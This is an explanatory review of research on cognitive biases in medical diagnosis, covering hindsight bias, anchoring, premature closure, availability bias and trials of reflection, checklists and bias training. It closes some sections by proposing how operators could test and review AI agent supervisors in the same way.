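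### Knowing how the case ended

*Hindsight bias* means judging past reasoning more harshly, or an outcome as more foreseeable, because the outcome is known. Some researchers call the harsher judgement *outcome bias* instead. Croskerry and Campbell acknowledge the problem and call all their labels "probable", since nobody can observe a bias directly. They argue that people also learn through hindsight, and that it need not distort much if the reviewer knows the subject and assesses the information objectively.

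Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether knowledgeable reviewers can do this. They recruited 37 physicians. According to PSNet's summary, all were generalists who belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis. Each read eight cases and marked which biases from a list were present. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

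The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average number of biases might therefore look similar across groups of reviewers, even though the label on any particular case depended almost entirely on who had read it.

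The cases were deliberately ambiguous and the readers could not interview the doctor, so a defender of the cognitive autopsy could fairly question the near-zero agreement. The lack of interviews is a weaker reason to question the effect of the ending, because a doctor interviewed after a failure also knows how the case ended.

Estimates of how often cognitive biases occur also vary widely. In *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians and rated 12 of the studies as low quality. In the three that examined the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. Those three studies used simulated emergencies, written narratives and skin biopsies, which accounts for some of the spread, but the range is so wide that it gives almost no idea of how common anchoring is.

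Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured how knowing a case's outcome affects doctors' judgements of the care. They gave four written cases to 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners, and randomly assigned each doctor to see a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The doctors judged whether the care had been adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The results for three of the cases are below.

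| Case (intended quality of care) | Ending shown | Readers who called the care adequate | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| Trauma (below average) | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Good | 24% | 38.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
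| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome halved the share of readers who approved of care that was meant to be good. In the chest pain case, few readers approved of the care when they were not told the outcome, but three times as many did when they were told the patient turned out fine. A hospital that reviews only cases with bad outcomes will therefore condemn some sound decisions and miss poor ones that happened to turn out well.

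Some change in the estimated risk is reasonable, because a bad outcome is evidence that the risk was high. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk was equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and so estimates 15%. By Bayes' rule, learning that the patient did badly should raise that estimate to about 22%. Readers' estimates in the abdominal pain case rose from 15% to 32%, which would be justified only if they had been very unsure of the risk beforehand. The fall in approval from 84% to 44% is harder to defend, because the doctor in the case didn't know the outcome.

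In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the ending made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent, and that readers recognised the bad outcome as rare whichever ending they saw. If so, hindsight biases judgement most when the quality of care is doubtful, which is also when review is most needed.

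Reviewers can reduce the bias that comes from knowing the outcome, though they probably can't remove it. Marx and colleagues read each record in chronological order, starting with what the doctors knew at admission. Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit*, pairs of experts agreed very strongly without seeing each other's verdicts. But all of them knew that the patients had died, and the researchers could not rule out that both members of a pair were biased in the same way.

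Croskerry and Zwaan have since contributed to guidance on *root cause analysis*, which traces a failure in a system back to the fault that started it. In *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*, Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024) advise hospitals to begin at once, because memories of the circumstances fade within days, and to include the clinicians involved in the case on the review team. They say hospitals should decide whether a case calls for discipline by looking at the decisions and actions, not the outcome. They also recommend studying cases in which the diagnosis succeeded.

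### Measuring anchoring without a label

Some studies estimate error rates without reviewers. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) counts patients admitted with an emergency such as a stroke who had visited an emergency department shortly before, then subtracts the visits that would be expected anyway. For strokes, 9.7% of admissions followed such a visit, and the correction lowered the estimated error rate to 5.7%. This method can count probable missed diagnoses across very large numbers of patients, but it does not show the reasoning behind them.

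Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, also studied doctors' reasoning, using records of 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

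If doctors anchor on the triage entry, they should look less hard for a clot when it mentions heart failure. They did, even after Ly and colleagues adjusted for the patients' recorded characteristics and compared visits to the same doctor:

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
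| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that about as many clots turned up later in one group as in the other. If the nurse's words had been a good sign that the patient had no clot, testing less would have been sensible, and fewer clots should have turned up later. The result suggests that the doctors were responding to words with little bearing on whether there was a clot.

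The estimate for clots within 30 days is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a risk up to about a fifth lower when the entry mentioned heart failure. Testing fell by about a third, so a real difference in risk could explain part of the drop, and perhaps more if many patients were close to the point at which a doctor would order a test. The 30-day figure would also include any clots that formed after the visit. The lower rate of diagnosis in the emergency department is based on only about two clots before adjustment (0.05% of roughly 4,400 visits).

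As JournalFeed points out in a commentary, the patients whose triage entry mentioned heart failure were also more likely to have earlier admissions for worsening heart failure (43.6%, compared with 25.5% of the others). Ly and colleagues adjusted for this, but their data lacked some signs that a doctor would see at the bedside, such as swelling in both legs. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was back, in which case the patient, not the triage entry, influenced the doctor. Some of the tests that counted as looking for a clot also have other uses.

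The name of the effect is open to dispute. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) defines anchoring by how people weigh information rather than how they search for it, so ordering fewer tests looks more like confirmation bias. Ly and colleagues' finding does not depend on the name, since anyone can check that doctors ordered fewer tests after a certain kind of triage entry. Whatever the effect is called, a hospital could respond by having nurses record symptoms instead of diagnoses, as Ly and colleagues suggest. They think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

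### Reviewing the failures of AI agents

When an AI supervisor approves a bad result, whoever reads the trace to find the flaw in its reasoning is in the same position as the physicians who knew a case had ended badly. That reader will probably find about twice as many biases as if the run had gone well. People who study agent failures also disagree about the causes. For both reasons, a label such as "premature closure" in an incident report is weak evidence of what caused the incident.

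A label is more informative when reviewers also look for it in successful runs. Suppose they find premature closure in eight of ten failed runs. If they also find it in seven of ten successful runs, then by Bayes' rule its presence multiplies the odds of failure by only 8/7, and preventing it may achieve little. If they find it in two of ten successful runs, its presence multiplies the odds by 4 and the pattern deserves attention, though something else, such as a harder task, could still cause both the premature closure and the failure.

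The comparison is fair only if the reviewers do not know which runs failed. This is easier to arrange for agents than for patients. An operator can mix failed and successful runs of similar tasks, cut each trace off before the result appears, and give the shortened traces to several reviewers who work separately. Some traces will still reveal the outcome, for instance through a series of error messages. The same precaution makes sense when the reviewer is a language model, since Canale and Soulis found that a model can be good at explaining failures it knows about but poor at preventing them while a run is in progress.

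An operator can also copy Ly and colleagues by measuring whether the supervisor opens fewer files or runs fewer tests when a ticket already suggests a cause. In their study, it was unclear why nurses mentioned heart failure for some patients and not for others. The operator can avoid this problem by adding the suggestion to some tickets at random, which gives control similar to that in laboratory experiments on premature closure. If a run can be replayed, the operator can also make the supervisor carry out the check it skipped and see whether it reaches a different conclusion.

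## Experiments on doctors and medical students

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign doctors to see the same case with or without a misleading detail. If the doctors who saw the detail make more mistakes, the detail caused the extra ones. The drawback is that nearly all of these experiments use written descriptions instead of real patients.

### A misleading detail, early or late

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure premature closure directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They used cases with a *salient distracting finding*, a striking detail that points towards a wrong diagnosis. One patient is a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular and his liver tests are abnormal. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, but he also had surgery for prostate cancer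 five years ago, and a student who fixes on that may answer "recurrent prostate cancer".

The participants were 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 cases: four with no distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The version of each case was assigned at random, and no student saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and a computer recorded how long the student spent on each. Two experts scored every diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

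| | No distracting finding | At the end | At the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Share of diagnoses that were errors matching the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

Al Essa and colleagues tested whether a distracting finding makes students weigh two competing diagnoses, which should take longer, or settle on one too soon, which should take less time. Students took about 11% less time when the finding came early, but the decrease for late findings was not statistically significant.

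The best evidence is probably the 16% drop in time spent on the physical examination. In the lawyer's case, the added sentence is in the history, so it cannot explain faster reading on the next screen. The overall average, though, could have dropped merely because that sentence was easy to read.

The researchers had asked the students not to sacrifice accuracy, but also told them to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions encourage the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may have enlarged the effect. There was no unhurried group for comparison. Other research is little help. *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning*, in which Schmidt, Norman and colleagues reviewed 43 experiments on physicians, found conflicting results on time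 pressure.

The difference in accuracy between the early (0.11) and late (0.17) conditions was not significant either. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading detail lowers accuracy and that an early one shortens reading time, but it does not show that an early detail lowers accuracy more than a late one. The researchers also did not report whether the cases each student rushed through were the ones that student got wrong.

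### Bias, ignorance or good reasoning?

Al Essa and colleagues think that students accepted the diagnosis suggested by the early detail and then put less effort into the rest of the case. They write that "the biasing information is the culprit" and regard premature closure as a result of misplaced confidence rather than a bias in itself.

They concede that confirmation bias could produce the same result if students read on mainly to verify the diagnosis they already had. The shorter reading times are slight evidence against this. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, a simulation study, found that confirmation bias was associated with prolonged and narrow evaluation of a hypothesis, but there too researchers had to infer the bias from what people said and did.

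They also point to lack of knowledge, which must have mattered, since the students scored only 0.27 without the distracting detail. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same students, with the same knowledge, did worse when the detail was present.

Norman doubts that there is any bias. To a student, the lawyer's old cancer is another finding, and by Bayes' rule it should make a recurrence more probable. Norman modeled a Bayesian diagnosis of this case with an AI system and reports that the system behaved as he expected.

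He is right that a fall in accuracy does not prove faulty reasoning, since true information can mislead. But the detail's position should make no difference. He accepts this, and replies that the position had only a small effect on the students.

The position of a distracting finding had a large effect on diagnostic accuracy in an earlier experiment by Mamede and colleagues, *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014). They gave 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam six simple and six complex cases. On the complex cases, accuracy was 0.43 with no distracting finding, 0.36 with one at the end and 0.18 with one at the beginning. The difference between early and late was far larger than chance would explain. Norman's objection might explain the fall from 0.43 to 0.36, but it cannot explain why accuracy halved from 0.36 to 0.18 when the same detail moved to the beginning.

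The reading times are harder to interpret. A Bayesian who must read every finding has no reason to speed up, but one with little time might reasonably skim once a diagnosis looks probable enough. The order of the findings can then affect the diagnosis even if every calculation is correct, as with any stopping threshold. Students who had just heard that first impressions are usually right could have been reasoning this way. Whether skimming was sensible depends on how often the rest of a case overturns the first impression, which the students had no way of knowing.

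A better test of Norman's view uses information that should not raise the probability of a disease. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, gave 55 Canadian residents four short referral letters and asked how probable a particular disease was. Some letters included typical features of the disease that do not help to identify it. Obesity, for example, is typical of Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, but is also common in people without it. Adding such features multiplied the residents' estimated odds of the disease by 2.8.

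Phang and colleagues also asked residents whether they agreed with an absurd statistic before they read a letter. One version put the prevalence of an overactive thyroid among young women who had lost weight at over 95%, and another put it at under 0.000001%. Residents who had seen a figure favouring the disease gave it about twice the odds. They had only 90 seconds per letter, but neither response follows from Bayes' rule, even under time pressure.

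### Speed is a poor sign of error

Residents do not seem to react to distracting findings as the students did. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) gave 68 Dutch residents six cases, three of which had an early distracting finding. The residents spent more time on those cases and felt less confident about them. They may have known enough to notice that later findings did not fit, whereas the students were inexperienced and in a hurry. Al Essa and colleagues' explanation therefore probably does not apply to doctors in general. The two teams share several members, but one paper calls the resulting error anchoring and the other premature closure.

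Fast diagnoses are often correct. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found that 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach wrong ones. Easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and more likely to be diagnosed correctly.

In one simulation, doctors usually reached the correct diagnosis even when observers judged that they had shown premature closure. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, watched 25 newly qualified doctors handle 70 simulated emergencies with a mannequin and actors. Two assessors found premature closure in 79% of the sessions and search satisficing in 90%, but the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions. At least 42 of the 55 sessions with premature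 closure must therefore have ended in the correct diagnosis. This suggests that a finding of premature closure is weak evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. Reviews that examine only failures can't show this because they have no correct diagnoses for comparison.

### Misled by a recent case

*Availability bias* means judging something more probable because examples of it come easily to mind. A doctor who has just seen hepatitis may diagnose it again in the next patient with jaundice. This could be good reasoning during an outbreak, so experimenters use practice cases, which give no evidence about what disease the next patient has.

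In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues first asked 36 residents to evaluate diagnoses for six cases. The residents then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others, which a simple account of availability bias does not easily explain.

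Reading about a disease may be enough to make doctors misdiagnose cases that resemble it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they scored 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

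Other attempts to demonstrate availability bias failed. Staal and colleagues used Mamede's method with more than three times as many residents as the 2010 study and found no significant effect. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, so that even a slight influence from an earlier case should have been detectable. Earlier cases made no difference to residents or experienced emergency physicians but helped medical students, who named one of the two plausible diagnoses 84% to 94% of the time after seeing a related case and 73% of the time otherwise. Availability bias therefore seems real but inconsistent, and a recent case can also remind a beginner of a plausible diagnosis.

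### Knowledge as protection

Some doctors may resist misleading information because they know more about the diseases involved. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tested whether 62 residents knew the *discriminating findings* that separate a disease from others that look like it. Each resident saw the name of a disease and then 24 findings, one at a time, with two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to that disease.

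The residents also diagnosed four cases that resembled ones they had recently seen. The half who knew more gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 for the other half. On four cases without a recent look-alike, the two groups hardly differed (0.52 and 0.61). Both groups took equally long, so the better-informed residents did not do better by thinking longer. Mamede and colleagues' 2024 experiment with distracting findings had the same pattern.

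Doctors who know more may also differ in other ways, so teaching the knowledge to some doctors and not others is a stronger test. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, did this with 91 residents in Brazil. Each resident spent up to two hours working through cases of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For every case, they compared the possible diagnoses, listed the findings that separated them, and checked their answers against experts'. A week later they saw a misleading case from one of the two groups of diseases, then diagnosed new cases from both.

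The researchers compared residents who had trained on the same diseases as the misleading case with residents who had trained on the others. Rearranging their results by whether a resident had trained on the cases being diagnosed makes the effect of teaching easier to see:

| Average accuracy | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| After a misleading look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
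| Without one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The misleading case lowered accuracy by 0.12 among residents without the relevant training and by only 0.01 among those with it. However, *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, an editorial on the trial, raises the possibility that training made the cases easier without reducing the bias. If so, training should have improved accuracy about as much with or without a misleading case. It improved accuracy by 0.16 with one and 0.05 without, which suggests some protection against the bias, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17 for the corresponding published comparison).

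This may not matter to a hospital, since its patients benefit either way, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether knowledge protects better than awareness of bias. Mamede and colleagues write that courses on bias have made doctors more aware of it but have largely failed to improve their diagnoses, and Norman also finds little evidence that such teaching works. The evidence for knowledge is better, although none of these experiments compared the two directly. The protection knowledge gives is also narrow, because learning to tell apart the causes of jaundice should not help a doctor diagnose chest pain.

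In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included someone else's earlier assessment. Participants' estimates stayed close to that assessment, and their level of training made no significant difference.

### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

Patients increasingly arrive with a diagnosis in mind. In a 2025 Spanish experiment, Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that a diagnosis suggested by the patient significantly influenced physicians' decisions, which they attributed to anchoring. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, José and Laura Martínez accept the result but question the explanation. A patient who says "I think it's my heart" gives the doctor a hypothesis to confirm, so confirmation bias could have the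 same effect. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues had not asked the physicians what they suspected before they heard the patient's suggestion.

The two errors may need different remedies. A doctor who gives too much weight to a first impression might benefit from listing other diagnoses at the start, while one who orders only tests that could support a favoured diagnosis needs to look for evidence against it.

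Martínez and Martínez propose a 2×2 experiment. Half the doctors given a cue would receive an irrelevant one, such as hearing that this is the 47th patient of the day, and the other half would receive a suggested diagnosis. Within each half, some doctors would list their own hypotheses before the cue and some after it. A control group would receive no cue. An irrelevant number gives a doctor nothing to confirm, so if it shifts their judgement, the cause is anchoring. Comparing the two groups given a suggested diagnosis would show whether the suggestion influences doctors more before they have formed their own hypotheses.

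The irrelevant number is the weak part of this design. A number such as 47 might influence an estimate of probability, but it is hard to see how it could change a doctor's diagnosis from pneumonia to a blood clot. Finding no effect would therefore not rule out anchoring on a suggested diagnosis. Phang and colleagues' absurd statistics suit the purpose better because their residents also answered with a number, though those statistics do mention a disease.

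The other proposal, to record which tests doctors order, is more promising. Suppose a patient suggests a heart attack. If the doctor orders tests for a heart attack and none that could reveal a clot in the lungs, the search was one-sided, as expected with confirmation bias. If the doctor orders both kinds of test and the results point to a clot, but the doctor still diagnoses a heart attack, the doctor weighed the results badly. That could be anchoring, although people with confirmation bias also discount evidence they dislike.

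Martínez and Martínez also suggest timing the doctors, but a long pause could mean that a doctor is either defending a first impression or struggling to give it up. Mamede and colleagues interpreted their residents' extra time as an attempt to resist bias.

A doctor should also give more weight to suggestions from a source that has been reliable. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents first evaluated a series of suggested diagnoses that were either correct or incorrect. Seeing correct ones did not make residents more likely to accept a later wrong suggestion. They may not have learned how reliable the source was, so the result is not clearly good news.

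### Running the experiments on a supervisor

*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* compares ChatGPT with residents on cases from five experiments of this kind, including one with distracting findings. A similar test for an AI supervisor would use failed agent runs instead of patients. An operator could plant a known fault in each of 12 runs, such as a changed date format that makes a worker's tests fail. The distracting finding could be a log entry about a brief, unrelated database outage. The supervisor would read the evidence with this entry placed first, placed last or left out, and the timestamps would stay the same.

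Unlike the students, who saw each case only once, fresh copies of the supervisor can diagnose every version many times, with and without an instruction to hurry. Reading time has no close equivalent if the supervisor receives the whole trace at once. If it chooses which files to open, the operator can count how many it opens after seeing the outage and check whether any of them could reveal a different cause.

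The operator can also design the test to answer Norman's objection. Because the operator plants the faults, they can make the outage entry appear equally often with each one and tell the supervisor this. The entry is then not evidence for any particular fault, so if it changes the diagnosis, the supervisor has made a mistake.

The same set-up could directly compare knowledge with awareness of bias, which these medical experiments did not do. Some copies would receive a list of findings that distinguish similar faults, some a warning about bias, and some neither. The test should also include runs without a distracting entry. Otherwise, a list that made every fault easier to diagnose would appear to protect against bias.

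The operator could also help to separate anchoring from confirmation bias by adding a suggested cause to some tickets at random, and varying whether the suggestion comes before or after the supervisor lists its own hypotheses. When the supervisor reaches a wrong diagnosis, the operator could give a fresh copy the same test results without the suggestion. If the fresh copy finds the right fault, the evidence was good enough and the first copy probably misjudged it. If it also fails, the operator should give it the results of the checks that the first copy skipped. If it then succeeds, the first copy's search was probably too narrow.

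## Trials of safeguards for clinicians

Some safeguards against diagnostic error make a doctor think again about a case, and others have a second person review it. Researchers have tested reflection, checklists and bias training almost entirely on written cases. The evidence on second readers is better, because many breast screening programmes have two people examine every mammogram and later learn which women had cancer.

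### The average effect of thinking again

Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace*, pooled 29 experimental studies, with 2,732 participants, of tools that doctors could use at work to improve their reasoning, such as checklists and instructions to reflect. Results varied widely, and much of the variation came from three studies that let people train with the tool before the test. Without those three, the average effect was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

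The unit is Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two groups relative to the spread of individual scores:

$$g = \frac{\text{average with the tool} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}.$$

In one trial with medical students, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.25. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations would therefore raise average accuracy from, for example, 47% to 52%, or one more correct diagnosis in every twenty cases. The confidence interval runs from about one more correct diagnosis in forty cases to one more in fourteen. Staal and colleagues call the effect small but clinically important, and they ask for larger studies and tests in practice.

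Earlier reviews were more favourable. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found consistent benefits from guided reflection and from "cognitive forcing", which makes a doctor stop and consider alternatives. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of 4,380 medical professionals and estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52). It did not estimate the effect of workshops, checklists or feedback because the studies had too many methodological problems.

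Prakash and colleagues covered studies published up to 2016, whereas Staal and colleagues searched up to October 2021, by which time some trials had found no benefit. The early successes also came largely from one circle of researchers. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) lists the five studies behind the 2016 review's conclusion about guided reflection, and Mamede co-wrote four of them. This overlap makes trials by other teams more valuable, though it doesn't make the early results wrong.

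### Deliberate reflection

Mamede and colleagues developed the best-known version of guided reflection, *deliberate reflection*. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and write down an initial diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were true but that are absent.
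5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

At an outpatient visit, the doctors treating the man with the brain tumour could have listed the first biopsy as evidence for vasculitis and the growing lesions as evidence against it. They could have listed shrinking lesions as "expected but absent". People easily overlook a missing finding, yet it can be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that treatment shrinks the lesions in 80% of patients with vasculitis and 5% of patients with a tumour. The probability that the lesions fail to shrink is then 0.20 with vasculitis and 0.95 with a tumour, so this result multiplies the odds of a tumour relative to vasculitis by almost five.

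In Mamede and colleagues' 2010 experiment on availability bias, residents became more accurate when they used deliberate reflection to diagnose the misleading cases again. According to Kuhn and colleagues, other trials found that deliberate reflection helped when cases were complex or when a patient's disruptive behaviour distracted the doctor. The residents in the 2010 experiment always made the quick diagnosis first, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. Monteiro and colleagues reported in 2015 that a second look "is not enough", so the lists of evidence probably contributed to the gain.

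Lambe and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2018 trial by comparing separate groups. They gave 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Ireland four written cases: appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. One group wrote down only a first impression. The other two had to complete a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

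| Average accuracy | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the student's list | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Reflection did not improve the final diagnosis. The students kept their first answer in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for more alternative diagnoses made no difference either, partly because students asked for six named about three.

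These students usually thought of the right diagnosis and then failed to choose it. The first group could give only one answer, so the trial can't show whether reflection brought the extra candidates to mind. But it suggests that listing evidence is of limited use to people who can't tell how strongly each finding favours one disease over another. This would fit the experiments in which knowledge of discriminating findings protected residents from misleading cases. Lambe and colleagues offer two other explanations, that novices may already reason slowly and analytically when asked for a first impression, and that the cases were difficult without being complex.

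Doctors who have learned deliberate reflection may still not use it unprompted. Kuhn and colleagues randomly assigned trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands to two groups, and 56 trainees completed the study. Half studied three worked examples of deliberate reflection and explained the procedure on video to an imaginary fellow trainee. The other half only diagnosed cases. One to three weeks later, everyone diagnosed four new cases while thinking aloud.

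Evidence against a diagnosis, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up 31% of the points raised by participants who had learned the procedure for deliberate reflection and 29% of those raised by the untrained group. Accuracy was 0.59 in the trained group and 0.51 in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of 28. Yet 11 of the 17 usable videos described the procedure perfectly. The untrained group may have been reflecting already, since the cases were hard and thinking aloud slows people down. A hospital that wants deliberate reflection would still be wise to require it for each case. An operator can do the same with an AI supervisor by writing the steps into its prompt.

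### Checklists of diseases and checklists of biases

A *differential diagnosis checklist* lists possible causes of a particular symptom. A *debiasing checklist* has general questions for the doctor, such as whether they have considered alternatives or been biased. It is more convenient because the same checklist works for any patient, whatever the symptom.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared a list of diseases with a general prompt. In Berlin, 90 fourth-year students each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, all played on video by the same actor. The students could order any of 30 tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis, and a second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses, which contained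 the correct one for only half of the patients. The researchers warned these students that the list might not include the correct diagnosis.

| | Control | Told to list diagnoses | Given a list with the correct diagnosis | Given a list without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Share of cases where the student wrote down the correct diagnosis | – | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
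| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

The list raised accuracy sharply when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it did not, accuracy was slightly lower than in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The general prompt had little effect. Students in all groups ordered similar numbers of tests, so the list seems to have worked by reminding them of a disease they already had the evidence to recognise.

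Whether such a list is worth having depends on how often it includes the right answer. If that happens in a share $p$ of cases, the average change in accuracy is

$$0.26\,p - 0.06\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds about 0.19. On a pessimistic reading of Kämmer and colleagues' confidence intervals, with a gain of 0.11 and a loss of 0.15, $p$ would have to exceed 0.58. A good list of common causes should pass even the stricter test.

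However, the average hides a problem for patients with unusual conditions, whom doctors already find hard to diagnose. Their diseases are more likely to be missing from the list. Students were also about ten points more confident with a list than without one, even when the list omitted the answer. A doctor who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test. Adding an explicit entry for "something else", the remedy from probability theory, might help, but this experiment used only the general warning.

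Kämmer and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which a list of diseases improved accuracy on difficult cases, but they conclude that no one has shown that general checklists substantially reduce errors. They also cite evidence that a computer's interpretation of an electrocardiogram helps doctors when it is correct and can mislead them when it is wrong.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a general checklist called SLOW. Its letters prompt the doctor to ask "Sure?", look for what is lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst-case scenario. They recruited 300 medical professionals online, but only 76 gave usable answers. Participants were given ten cases designed to trigger biases. Those who had to complete the checklist after each case got 2.8 right on average, and those without it got 3.1.

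The trial was smaller than planned, but its confidence interval excludes a benefit of more than about half a case in ten. The researchers had hoped for a gain of about one case in ten. The two groups took similar amounts of time, so the tool did not reliably slow people down. Some participants may have clicked through the prompts.

Doctors liked SLOW anyway. In separate interviews, the researchers asked 20 students and doctors to think aloud through the cases, and those who used the tool felt it made them more thoughtful. O'Sullivan and Schofield thought some of the users' treatment plans were safer, even when the initial diagnosis was no more accurate. But the trial did not measure treatment plans, and users' approval is poor evidence that the tool prevents errors.

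### Teaching doctors about bias

Hospitals and medical schools also run courses on cognitive bias. Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 17 studies of such courses, training in debiasing strategies, and tools such as checklists. Eight studies reported more accurate diagnoses and five reported no improvement. The other four did not aim to improve accuracy and mostly measured other outcomes, such as knowledge of biases.

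Tung and Melchiorre count six successes among the eight studies that taught people about bias, but a tally gives a tiny effect in a small study as much weight as a large effect in a big one. The eight also include Mamede and colleagues' "immunising" trial, in which residents learned to tell similar diseases apart, so it is better evidence for teaching medicine than for teaching about bias.

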